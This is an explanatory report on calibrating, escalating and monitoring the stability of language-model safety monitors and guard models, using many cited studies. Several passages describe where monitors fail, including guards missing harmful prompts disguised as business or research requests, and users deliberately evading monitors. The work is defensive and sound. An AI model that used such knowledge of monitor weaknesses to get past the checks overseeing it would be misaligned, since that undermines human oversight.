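Suppose a monitor gives a flag probability of 0.999 and the temperature T is 6. The log-odds are log(0.999 / 0.001) = 6.91. Dividing by 6 gives 1.15, and the rescaled probability is σ(1.15), or about 0.76. Scores move toward 0.5 when T is above 1 and away from it when T is below 1. The operator chooses the T that makes the correct labels most probable overall on a set of labeled items.

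Hu's fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, and temperature scaling reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Mistral's ECE fell from 19.8% to 3.5%, and Llama's fell from 36.8% to 11.8%. Llama's calibration was still poor, probably because a single temperature cannot correct both overconfidence and a strong tendency to flag. Platt scaling, an older method that Guo and colleagues describe, also adds a constant to the log-odds and could correct both.

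Liu and colleagues got much smaller gains from temperature scaling on guard models. It changed average ECE on requests by between −2.2 and +0.1 points. On answers, it lowered average ECE by 0.5 to 3.3 points for eight of the nine guards but raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%.

The most likely reason for the difference is the data used to choose T. Hu fitted it on half of the benchmark items and tested it on the other half. Liu and colleagues fitted it on XSTest and applied it to other datasets, as an operator without labels would have to do. This lowered the original Llama Guard's ECE on WildGuard's requests from 28.6% to 26.0%. When they fitted T on 100 examples from WildGuard's training data, the ECE fell to 19.9%. Even a hundred labeled messages from an operator's own traffic may therefore improve calibration more than a large public benchmark would.

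Temperature scaling does not change the monitor's verdicts if the threshold is 0.5, because scores stay on the same side of 0.5. With any other threshold, the operator has to convert the threshold along with the scores to keep the same verdicts. Otherwise, a monitor that flags scores above 0.9 would stop flagging the item in the example, whose score fell from 0.999 to 0.76.

### Correcting for prevalence

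A score that is well calibrated on a balanced test set will be far too high on live traffic if harmful messages are rare. Suppose the 0.76 in the example is correct for a test set in which half the items are harmful. Its odds are 0.76 / 0.24, or about 3.2 to 1. If only 1% of live messages are harmful, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so

live odds = 3.2 × (1 / 99) ≈ 0.032

This corresponds to a probability of about 3%. A message would be more likely harmful than not only if its score on the balanced scale exceeded 0.99. The same correction applies to LLaDA-Guard, because Lek and colleagues derive its probability by assuming that safe and unsafe items are equally common.

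This calculation assumes that live traffic has the same kinds of harmful and harmless messages as the test set, in different proportions. That assumption is doubtful for benchmarks full of harmless messages that look harmful. Labeling a sample of live traffic would be safer, though if 1% of messages are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten harmful ones.

A 3% chance of harm can justify a flag if a miss is much worse than a false alarm. If a miss is λ times as bad, flagging is the better choice when the probability of harm exceeds 1 / (1 + λ), which is 9% when λ is 10 and 1% when λ is 100. An operator can use this rule only if the monitor's probabilities are accurate on the operator's own traffic, which is the main practical reason to calibrate a monitor.

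### Contextual calibration

Unlike temperature scaling, contextual calibration requires no labeled examples. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) introduced the method to correct a language model's general bias toward certain answers. When the prompt contained no examples, the correction raised the largest tested model's accuracy at sorting news articles by topic from 43.9% to 73.9%.

The operator first gives the monitor an input with no content, such as a blank space, and records the probability it assigns to each label. For every real message, the operator divides each label's probability by the recorded probability for that label and rescales the results to sum to one.

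Llama Guard 3 gives a blank request a 90.5% probability of "safe" and 9.5% of "unsafe". Suppose it gives a real request a 30% probability of "unsafe". Dividing each probability by its blank-request value gives 0.30 / 0.095 = 3.16 for "unsafe" and 0.70 / 0.905 = 0.77 for "safe", so the corrected probability of "unsafe" is 3.16 / (3.16 + 0.77), or about 80%. This correction changes the verdict from "safe" to "unsafe", which temperature scaling would not do.

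Contextual calibration treats any preference for one label on a blank input as bias, even though a blank request is safe. WildGuard gives a blank request a 99.5% probability of being safe, so after the correction it would flag any request with more than a 0.5% probability of being unsafe. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the correction raised WildGuard's average expected calibration error (ECE) on requests from 14.4% to 24.1%. It lowered average ECE by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points for the other five guard models that judge requests.

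When the guards classified answers, contextual calibration raised the average expected calibration error (ECE) of seven of the nine. This method adjusts a model's scores using its output on a supposedly neutral input, such as "N/A". *Batch Calibration* (2023) suggests a possible reason for the higher error. In tasks that compare two texts, putting "N/A" in both places can make the model treat them as matching, so the input is not neutral. The same could happen when a guard judges an answer, because it also reads two texts, the prompt and the answer.

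Batch calibration avoids blank inputs by estimating the model's bias toward one label from its average output on a batch of real, unlabeled messages. But that average also depends on how many of the messages are actually harmful, so the method can correct for a bias that isn't there. On a dataset with only harmful requests, it raised WildGuard's ECE from 4.4% to 25.2%. Traffic that is nearly all harmless would probably cause a similar problem in the other direction.

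### Sending doubtful items to people

An operator can use the ranking to let the monitor decide the items it is most confident about and send the rest to reviewers. Hu measured selective risk (the error rate on the items the monitor decides) with no items sent for review, with the least confident 20% sent, and with the least confident half sent. The last column shows the share of the monitor's errors that fall in the reviewed half, calculated from these risks. A randomly chosen half would contain about 50% of the errors.

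| Model | None reviewed | 20% reviewed | 50% reviewed | Share of errors in the reviewed half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% | 64% |

Review reduces a strong model's error rate by a larger proportion. At 50% coverage, Qwen2.5-32B's error rate falls by about two thirds, from 13.6% to 4.4%, while OLMo's falls by less than a quarter, from 32.2% to 24.7%. OLMo's low ECE did not indicate that review would help it less.

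Temperature scaling would not change any figure in the table. It changes the scores but not their order, so an item scored 0.999 still ranks above one scored 0.9, and the same items stay at the bottom of the ranking and go to human reviewers. Only a different confidence signal or a different model can change which items the reviewers see.

OLMo's confidence is also not comparable across types of content. When Hu ranked items separately within each benchmark, OLMo's average risk at 50% coverage fell from 24.7% to 19.3%. An operator might get a similar gain by reviewing a fixed share of each type of content.

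The 50% figures are far from practical for most products, since a service with a million messages a day could not have people read half of them. Selective risk also weights misses and false alarms equally. Harmful messages that the monitor passes with high confidence never reach a reviewer.

Operators can also choose the review threshold to meet an error target. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human labels to set an uncertainty threshold for a language model that judges whether answers are correct, so that its probability of a wrong verdict stays below a chosen level. If the model is too uncertain, it searches the web and tries again. If it is still too uncertain, it leaves the item for a person. Such guarantees normally require new items to resemble the labeled ones, but users trying to evade a safety monitor would deliberately make theirs different.

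### Learning when to ask a person

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second, much simpler model to predict whether a prompted monitor's verdict was correct. The second model uses the monitor's token probabilities, its stated confidence, and whether it chose one of two extra options instead of yes or no. One option is for items that lack enough evidence, and the other is for cases the policy doesn't clearly cover. An operator could send items that lack evidence to a senior reviewer and treat unclear coverage as a reason to revise the policy.

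The researchers tested this on OpenAI's moderation data, with about 900 test verdicts per model, of which 150 were wrong. For GPT-4o-mini, the learned model found nearly as many errors as the best single signal while sending reviewers less than half as many verdicts. The learned model sent 148 verdicts, about 105 of them wrong, and the single signal sent 331, about 117 of them wrong. These error counts are inferred from the published F1 scores.

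The reported savings are less convincing. Bachar and colleagues report a cost of $38 for the learned model, $132 for the best single signal and $127 for no human review. They assume that a review costs about 64% as much as an error, so 148 reviews alone would cost about $80, more than the $38 reported for the learned model. Their formula subtracts the cost of each error that reviewers catch, though it never added that cost. Counting every review and every missed error once gives about $118 for the learned model and $207 for the single signal. The learned model is still clearly cheaper than the single signal, but only slightly cheaper than the $127 for no review. Review would save more where an error costs far more than a few minutes of someone's time, as it does for serious harms.

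For most of the monitors, removing token probabilities from the learned model increased costs more than removing any other signal. Removing stated confidence increased costs by roughly 5% to 15%, so the signals are partly complementary. Asking the monitors to reason first raised their confidence and worsened their calibration, and Bachar and colleagues left those results out of their main comparison.

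The method worked less well on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. It ranked errors better than the best single signal for all seven monitors tested on text, but clearly better for only three of the nine tested on videos. Each video test set contained just 45 errors, so small differences mean little. Bachar and colleagues did not test guard models, whose categories did not match those in the video data, so it is unknown whether learned escalation would help a guard as much as it helped GPT-4o-mini.

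## Stability over time: rater drift, repeated runs and model updates

A threshold or temperature that an operator fits in January is useful in June only if the monitor still judges messages the same way. Exam boards have long had this problem with essay markers and call it rater drift. Some of their methods for detecting it also work for monitors.

### Drift in exam markers

Human marks vary a lot even before any drift. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a paper on chat-based exams, summarizes a century of research on such variation. In 1912 and 1913, Starch and Elliott found that teachers' marks for identical exam papers were spread over dozens of points. More recently, Messer and colleagues found almost no agreement among 28 graders in computing education who shared a rubric, and the graders were inconsistent when they marked the same work again. In a British clinical exam for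 doctors, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25.

An exam board can check whether its markers have drifted by asking them to re-score old papers, called anchors. Because the papers haven't changed, a consistent change in the scores must come from the markers. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* describes a statewide test in which the second year's markers re-scored papers from the first year. The researchers used the difference in scores to put both years on the same scale.

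Researchers can also estimate strictness from ordinary marks, using a many-facet Rasch model. For a pass-or-fail mark, the model is

log( P(pass) / P(fail) ) = quality of the essay − severity of the marker

An essay of quality 0 has a 50% chance of passing with a marker of severity 0. With a marker of severity 0.5, the log-odds of passing are −0.5, which is a 38% chance. The full model adds terms for task difficulty and for each step on a longer marking scale. To look for drift, researchers estimate each marker's severity separately for each period.

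This works only if markers have some essays in common, and it measures each marker's severity relative to the others. If all the markers became stricter together and nobody re-scored an old essay, the lower scores would appear in the model as a decline in essay quality.

Congdon and McQueen (2000), in *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, applied the model to 16 markers who scored writing by 8,285 elementary school students over seven days. The markers re-scored the first day's work at the end. Ten of the 16 differed significantly in severity between the first day and the last.

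Individual markers are also hard to predict over longer periods. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the markers of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014 and found that their strictness and consistency both changed from one exam to the next. Corrections based on a marker's past ratings therefore work only for a limited time. *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework* estimated the strictness of raters in a US medical licensing exam and used those estimates to adjust later ratings. Over several months the adjustments could become much less useful, and in some cases they made the ratings worse.

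Rater drift does not always change final scores much. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that drift over three rounds of testing changed students' scores by less than one point, on scales 432 to 582 points wide. Measurement Inc. is a test-scoring company, so it has an interest in this result, but the result is plausible because a student's score combines many items, and the essay markers became stricter on some traits and more lenient on others. Drift in a monitor's decision about a single message would not average out in this way.

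### Drift in observers who think nobody is checking

Psychologists found larger changes in observers who record behavior, such as classroom disruptions. In a 1970 study by John Reid, observers' agreement with a trusted record fell by an average of 25 percentage points when they believed nobody was checking them.

In *Measuring the reliability of observational data* (1973), two assessors checked observers' work, each using a slightly different version of the recording rules. When the observers knew which assessor was checking, they agreed more with that person than with the other, so they evidently adjusted their criteria to match. When they did not know about the checks, they agreed much less with both assessors. They also recorded disruptive behavior less often than the assessors did, which in a safety reviewer would mean a higher miss rate.

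*Effects of instructional set and experimental influence on observer reliability* compared observers who expected no checks, random checks or spot checks. Reliability fell in all three groups as soon as they moved from training to real data collection. In the spot-check group, reliability was higher on the days of the checks than just before and after them.

These results suggest that the usual remedies have limits. Retraining helps, but the benefit may not last once raters return to ordinary work, and training does not remove the differences between raters. Check items that supervisors mix into the normal workload reflect raters' usual performance only if raters cannot recognize them.

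A third remedy is double scoring. *Two methods for the practical analysis of rating data* (2003) describes a version in which two raters, drawn at random from a list, score each performance independently, and their combined rating replaces the individual ones. This reduces the effect of one rater's drift but cannot correct a change that all the raters share.

### Running the same monitor again

The simplest equivalent of re-marking is to run a monitor twice on the same message. The verdicts may differ because a language model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has assigned. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The arithmetic is the same as in temperature scaling, but here it changes which answer the model gives. With two possible verdicts, the odds become

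odds of "unsafe" = ( p("unsafe") / p("safe") )^(1/T)

If a model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.75 and "safe" 0.25 for a message, then at temperature 1 it flags the message on 75% of runs, and two runs disagree 37.5% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the odds of "unsafe" from 3 to 9, so the model flags the message on 90% of runs and two runs disagree 18% of the time. At temperature 0, the model always picks the likelier token. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which LLM judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

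#### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, 256 + 1 rounds to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding the two ones first gives 258. Real systems usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes the differences far smaller but does not remove them.

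A shared server processes many customers' requests in batches, and it may split up its calculations differently depending on the batch size. The same message can then get slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times. If a monitor gives its verdict in one token, this matters only when the two verdicts are almost equally likely. A monitor that reasons first may generate hundreds of tokens, and a near-tie between candidates for any one of them can change the reasoning that follows.

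Purpose-trained classifiers have the same rounding errors, but most output a single score or a short verdict. Operators who run one on their own hardware can also keep the software and batch size fixed, which customers of a hosted model cannot do.

#### How much verdicts vary

In Safety-Flag, Hu ran 25 combinations of model and benchmark with three random seeds each. The standard deviation of the false-alarm and miss rates across seeds was at most 0.012, with a median of zero. Each rate is based on about 100 items, so 0.012 is roughly one item. Hu's models always chose the most likely token, so the seed could have almost no effect. The result is therefore weak evidence about the stability of a monitor that samples its answers or reasons before answering.

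Norman and colleagues provide a better test, although their 541,000 judgments are about general answer quality, not safety. They ran 17 of their 21 judges three to five times on the same comparisons, at temperature 0 and with caching turned off so that the servers could not return stored answers. On average, two runs gave the same verdict on about 94% of MT-Bench comparisons and 91% of the harder JudgeBench ones. The paper calls these figures Krippendorff's alphas, but they match the raw agreement implied by another column of the same table. Individual judges ranged from 84% (GLM-5 on JudgeBench) to 99% (Qwen 3 8B on MT-Bench). Norman and colleagues turned off or limited reasoning in the models that allowed it, so reasoning judges might vary more.

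Qwen 3 8B was unusual in being both highly repeatable and strongly biased by answer position. Of the eight judges that scored above 0.95 for repeatability on MT-Bench, only Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash had strong position bias, though they were also the two most repeatable. On JudgeBench, two runs of Qwen disagreed on only 2% of comparisons, but swapping the order of the answers changed 37% of its verdicts. A strong preference for one position may make a judge more repeatable, because it settles doubtful cases the same way in every run.

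Some tests find almost no variation. In *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of how robots behave around people, a model judge re-scored 273 recorded episodes and reproduced every original outcome. With a sample of this size, the true rate of change could still be about 1%. Each outcome may also depend on several smaller judgments, some of which could have changed without changing the outcome.

#### Voting over repeated runs

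Running the same monitor several times and taking the majority verdict makes the verdict more repeatable but hardly more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested this with models that judge which of two answers is better. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on LLMBar, a difficult test, was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

The reason is that repeated runs mostly make the same mistakes. For the Qwen3 models, the correlation between errors in different runs was 0.94 to 0.97, so by the formula for effective votes, five runs were worth less than 1.1 independent ones. For MiniMax's models, the correlation was about 0.7, and five runs were worth about 1.3 or 1.4.

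#### Being right every time

Even a small error rate adds up when a monitor has to be right repeatedly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but averaged 85.8% when the score required them to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

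Ordinary errors can produce a drop of about this size. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will be right four times in a row only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89). Weaker models did much worse. The least consistent one scored 18.6% on the strict measure, although it succeeded at least once on nearly every group. This is a concern for operators who use small, cheap models as monitors.

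The test is quite different from safety monitoring. About 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, and Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had failed. The strict score also combines repetition with rewording, so it does not measure how much of the drop comes from randomness alone.

### When the model behind a monitor changes

Replacing the model is more like changing raters than like drift in a single rater. Yang and colleagues measured the effect by keeping the answers fixed and changing only the judge. The table shows how often the smallest and largest Qwen3 judges they tested matched the reference labels on four test sets.

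| Test set | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| Chatbot Arena sample | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% |

The larger model was clearly better on the first two. The declines on the other two are small enough to be due to chance, but operators still cannot assume that a bigger model will do better on their own task. Most of the gain on LLMBar came from the first increase in size, from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters.

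Yang and colleagues also compared four MiniMax releases. Accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 percentage points between successive releases, and no change was statistically significant. However, many verdicts can change even when accuracy doesn't. If an update corrects five verdicts in every hundred and makes five correct ones wrong, accuracy stays the same but 10% of verdicts change. Users would notice that the service now blocks messages it used to accept. The balance between misses and false alarms could also shift.

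The software around the model can also change the results. In another of Yang and colleagues' experiments, two judges debated before they decided, and accuracy rose by up to 32 points. But when the software could not read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A, and the researchers kept no record of how often this happened, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate. Similarly, if an updated model words its verdicts differently and a monitor's software treats unreadable replies as "safe", the miss rate will rise even if the model's judgment is as good as before.

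#### Changes to hosted models

Customers of a hosted model do not always choose when it changes. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, sent the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of sensitive questions that the model answered directly fell from 21% to 5%. This second result is more relevant to monitoring because it suggests a change in what the model treated as dangerous. OpenAI had announced the new version, but software that requested "gpt-4" without specifying a version switched to it automatically.

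A hosted model can also behave differently even when its weights have not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes server faults that intermittently made Claude's answers worse over several weeks. In the worst hour, one fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Norman and colleagues warn that hosted models sometimes change without notice, but they ran all their tests within five weeks, so they could not measure how often this happens. Long-term measurements of prompted monitors would be useful.

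Operators can reduce the risk by requesting a dated version where one exists. Norman and colleagues list some models with a date, such as claude-haiku-4-5-20251001, and others without one, such as gpt-5.4. The weights of a dated version should stay fixed, but the company can still change its servers and will eventually retire the version.

### When the classifier stays fixed and everything else moves

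An operator who downloads a guard model such as Llama Guard can keep the same weights for years. The model's verdict on a given message will then stay the same, apart from rounding differences. This is an advantage over a hosted model, but it doesn't guarantee that the classifier will be accurate on new kinds of messages.

New messages may use slang or describe threats that a fixed classifier's training data did not include. Qwen3Guard's poor results on unsafe workplace instructions show how badly such a classifier can do on new content, although they came from a different test set rather than the passage of time. If the policy changes, a conventional classifier will keep enforcing the old one until someone retrains it.

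Even with unchanged weights, an activation probe may score the same message differently after an update to the model it monitors. Thresholds and fitted temperatures, like the corrections for the medical examiners, can also go out of date if the monitor or its traffic changes.

### How far the comparison with people goes

A prompted monitor normally processes each message in a separate call, so its verdicts do not get worse over a long day, as a human reviewer's might. There is also no reason to expect it to perform better during an inspection. When the monitor and its settings are fixed, variation between runs is more like a human rater's day-to-day inconsistency than like drift.

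Model updates have no good equivalent among human reviewers. Reviewers drift separately, and in a large team some of the changes cancel out, but an update can affect every verdict at once. If 50 reviewers split a million harmless messages a day equally and one reviewer's false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 2%, the service gets 200 extra false alarms a day. If a single model judges all the messages and an update raises its rate by the same amount, the service gets 10,000 extra.

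A sudden change is at least easier to find than a gradual one. An operator who still has access to the old version can also run both versions on the same messages and compare each verdict, which an exam board can't do with a human marker whose habits have changed since last year.

### An anchor-set check for a deployed monitor

Operators can easily adapt the re-scoring method that exam boards use by regularly running the monitor on a fixed set of messages with carefully checked labels. For a service with a million messages a day, running the monitor on 1,000 labeled messages daily would add only 0.1% to the workload.

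Some anchors should be a random sample of ordinary traffic, and others should be borderline cases, whose verdicts are likely to change first. It is best to report the two groups separately, because borderline cases exaggerate how much verdicts on normal traffic have changed. The anchors should go through the same servers, prompt and software as live messages, with caching off so that the check doesn't return stored verdicts from before an update. Nobody should use the anchors to train a classifier or as examples in a prompt.

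The operator first runs the anchors at least three times to learn how many verdicts change between identical runs. After that, the check can run every day and before any planned change. Yang and colleagues recommend that evaluators record raw outputs, the share of replies the software could read, and the rule for handling unreadable ones. For a monitor, it would make sense to also record the model version, the prompt and any scores.

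Suppose that reruns usually change about ten of 1,000 verdicts, and that 40 change after an update.

| | Harmful anchors (500) | Harmless anchors (500) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed before, flagged now | 9 | 22 |
| Flagged before, passed now | 7 | 2 |

In total, 31 messages are newly flagged and nine are newly passed. If the monitor had become neither stricter nor more lenient, the two numbers should be about equal, and a split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. This comparison is McNemar's test, which Yang and colleagues also used.

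The update has reduced the miss rate by 0.4 percentage points (two more harmful anchors caught) and increased the false-alarm rate by 4 points (20 more harmless anchors flagged). If the same changes applied to 100,000 live messages, 1% of them harmful, the monitor would catch four more harmful messages and raise 3,960 more false alarms. Overall accuracy on the anchors has fallen by only 1.8 points, which might not concern someone who checked only that figure.

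A check of this size can miss smaller changes. If the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 2%, the classifier would flag only about five more of the 500 harmless anchors, and chance could explain that. Scores are more sensitive than verdicts, because a message's score can rise from 0.2 to 0.4 without crossing the threshold. If the interface provides token probabilities, an operator can average the change in log-odds over all the anchors and detect a shift before many verdicts change.

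The anchors are most useful when read together with the share of live messages that the monitor flags. If that share doubles while the anchor verdicts stay the same, the traffic has probably changed, perhaps because of an attack or a news event. If the anchor verdicts change too, the monitor is more likely to be the cause. The operator can then return to the old version, fix the prompt or refit the threshold on labeled messages.

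Neither figure will reveal a new kind of harm that the monitor has never flagged. People have to find those by labeling fresh samples of live traffic, including messages that the monitor passed. The operator can add some of these labeled messages to the anchor set. The labelers may also drift, so each new batch should include some old anchors that they can't distinguish from the new messages. If they now label those anchors differently, the operator needs to find out whether the policy has changed or only how the labelers apply it.

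## Rewording the instructions

Some edits to a monitor's instructions, such as a new rule about weapons, are meant to change its verdicts. Others, such as a clearer sentence or a different answer format, should leave every verdict unchanged. Testing only one kind of edit can mislead, because a monitor whose verdicts did not depend on its instructions at all would be perfectly stable under rewording.

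### A paraphrase and a swap of letters

Hu tested two harmless edits on four of Safety-Flag's general-purpose models and three of its benchmarks. One edit paraphrased the policy, and the other swapped the answer letters, so that B meant "flag" and A meant "do not flag". Each cell gives the false-alarm rate and then the miss rate.

| Model and benchmark | Original prompt | Paraphrase | Letters swapped |
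|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 97% / 0% | 49% / 1% | 33% / 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Ethics | 100% / 0% | 93% / 3% | 42% / 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WildGuard | 68% / 21% | 45% / 24% | 36% / 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest | 21% / 0% | 24% / 0% | 16% / 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Ethics | 12% / 47% | 12% / 51% | 20% / 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WildGuard | 12% / 27% | 13% / 30% | 6% / 33% |
| Gemma-2-9B, XSTest | 34% / 0% | 35% / 0% | 14% / 0% |
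| Gemma-2-9B, Ethics | 26% / 6% | 30% / 6% | 4% / 46% |
| Gemma-2-9B, WildGuard | 25% / 12% | 30% / 7% | 6% / 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B, XSTest | 9% / 16% | 14% / 4% | 5% / 25% |
| OLMo-2-7B, Ethics | 3% / 80% | 6% / 50% | 73% / 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B, WildGuard | 5% / 33% | 17% / 24% | 31% / 9% |

Hu summarizes the direction of error, meaning whether a model's false-alarm rate is higher or lower than its miss rate. The paraphrase preserved the direction in 11 of 12 cases, and the letter swap reversed it in four.

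Direction is a coarse measure, though. Llama's false-alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 49% under the paraphrase, but its direction counts as unchanged because it still missed almost nothing. Qwen and Gemma were stable, with no rate moving by more than five points. Each rate is based on only about 100 items, so shifts that small could be chance. Hu tested only one paraphrase, and another might have affected different models.

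Accuracy can hide these shifts. When the letters changed, Gemma's overall error on WildGuard only fell from 18.5% to 18%, but its false alarms fell from 25% to 6% and its misses rose from 12% to 30%.

Hu attributes the reversals to answer-position bias, a tendency to choose one option regardless of what it means. Llama and Gemma flagged fewer items on all three benchmarks after "flag" moved from option A to option B. OLMo seems biased toward B, since it flagged far more items on Ethics and WildGuard after the swap, though slightly fewer on XSTest.

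Part of Llama's apparent strictness in the comparison on the same items, where it seemed to flag nearly everything, came from the letter Hu assigned to "flag". Swapping the letters cuts its average error on these three benchmarks from 48% to 24%, level with OLMo's. Hu did not reword the guard models' prompts, so the test cannot show whether they are less sensitive to wording.

### A frontier model with twelve prompts

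Those four models are small and date from 2024, but newer and larger models can also be sensitive to wording. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge six chatbots' answers to the 400 requests in HarmBench, using 12 prompts that shared one definition of harm. Some prompts told Claude to break each answer into claims first, and some gave it an expert persona. Each combination of these two features came in three wordings.

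Claude classified between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers as harmful, depending on the prompt. For GPT-4.1, the share ranged only from 3.2% to 5.2%. The gap between the highest and lowest shares averaged 13.4 percentage points across the six chatbots.

Most of this came from surface wording. One system instruction read "Perform claim-level analysis of AI responses to assess potential harmfulness", and another read "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level". DeepSeek's harmful rate was 17.8% with one and 35.1% with the other. Unreadable verdicts do not explain such gaps, because they made up 3.6% to 5.4% of the output for every prompt.

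Kappa between pairs of prompts averaged 0.62. With about 12% of answers judged harmful, this means two prompts gave different verdicts on roughly 8% of answers. Some of that disagreement might also appear between two runs of the same prompt, but Zhang did not measure this.

Most of the effect came from copyright requests, whose harmful rate moved by 39.6 points between prompts, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, so it accounts for about four fifths of the total movement. The likely cause is an ambiguous policy. Zhang's prompts define a harmful answer as one with specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behavior, and it is unclear whether a page of song lyrics meets that definition. When the policy doesn't settle a case, a slightly sterner tone may be enough to change the verdict. An operator who finds one category this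 unstable would probably gain more from writing a clear rule for it than from searching for better phrasing.

Results for clear harms varied less with the wording. For chemical and biological requests, the harmful rate still moved by 4.3 points, which is a lot when the average is 5.5%. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment shows that the results depend on the prompt but not which prompt gives the right ones.

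*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that verdicts changed much less. As the researchers added reasons and then full details to a policy, 95% of Gemma 4's verdicts on randomly chosen posts and 96% of Qwen3.5's stayed the same throughout. But most random posts are presumably harmless under any wording, which raises these figures. Between 1% and 2% of posts lost their flag when the researchers added reasons. If the models had initially flagged 5% of posts, that would be 20% to 40% of all flags. Some of those changes may have been improvements, since the added text gave the models more information about the policy.

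*Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how models handle reclaimed slurs, found that adding definitions to the prompt improved some judgments and made others worse. The models often restated the definition instead of reasoning about the context.

### Guard models under seven templates

Developers usually train a guard model on one fixed layout of policy, message and answer format, so it might depend on that template more than a general-purpose model would. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested this by running five guards with seven templates each, most borrowed from other guards. The test set had 1,445 prompts, 935 of them labeled harmful.

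Young also compared ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The table covers the nine guards with published results for both groups. The last two columns are calculated from Young's accuracy figures, and they are ranges because Young does not report how each guard did on the ten harmless prompts in the new set.

| Guard | Accuracy range across templates | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
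|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 1.0 points | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 1.2 points | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 3.3 points | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 6.8 points | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 20.7 points | 66.2% | 27.6% | 47–49% | 22–30% |
| WildGuard 7B | – | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
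| ShieldGemma 9B | – | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | – | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | – | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% with a minimal generic template to 69.3% with one written for another guard, while Qwen3Guard's stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%. None of the five guards did best with its own template. Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian 3.3 did worst with theirs, although by margins small enough to be chance. So some guards depend on a learned template, but not all do. Young reports only accuracy for this test, so a shift between misses and false alarms, like Gemma's, would not show up.

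Young suggests that stability across templates may indicate how well a guard will handle unfamiliar attacks. The results in the table do not support this, because Qwen3Guard was the most stable of the five but lost the most accuracy on the new prompts.

These losses are partly due to the different mix of prompts in the two sets. Harmless prompts make up 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only ten of the 145 new ones, so a guard that rarely flags anything scores much worse on the new set even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both. This explains nearly all of Llama Guard 3 8B's 26-point loss but not Qwen3Guard's, since the share of harmful prompts Qwen3Guard caught fell from about 90% to about a third.

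Young thinks Qwen3Guard and similar models may have overfitted to public benchmarks, or even been trained on them. The drop may also be due to some of the new labels being wrong by ordinary standards. Young wrote the new prompts to disguise harmful requests as business or research, but the published examples include a customer asking for a late refund after a grandmother's death, which a safety guard should arguably allow. With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's drop. However, prompts written by one researcher to get past guards are not a random sample of new attacks. The published counts are also inconsistent, as the five sources listed add up to 1,545 prompts.

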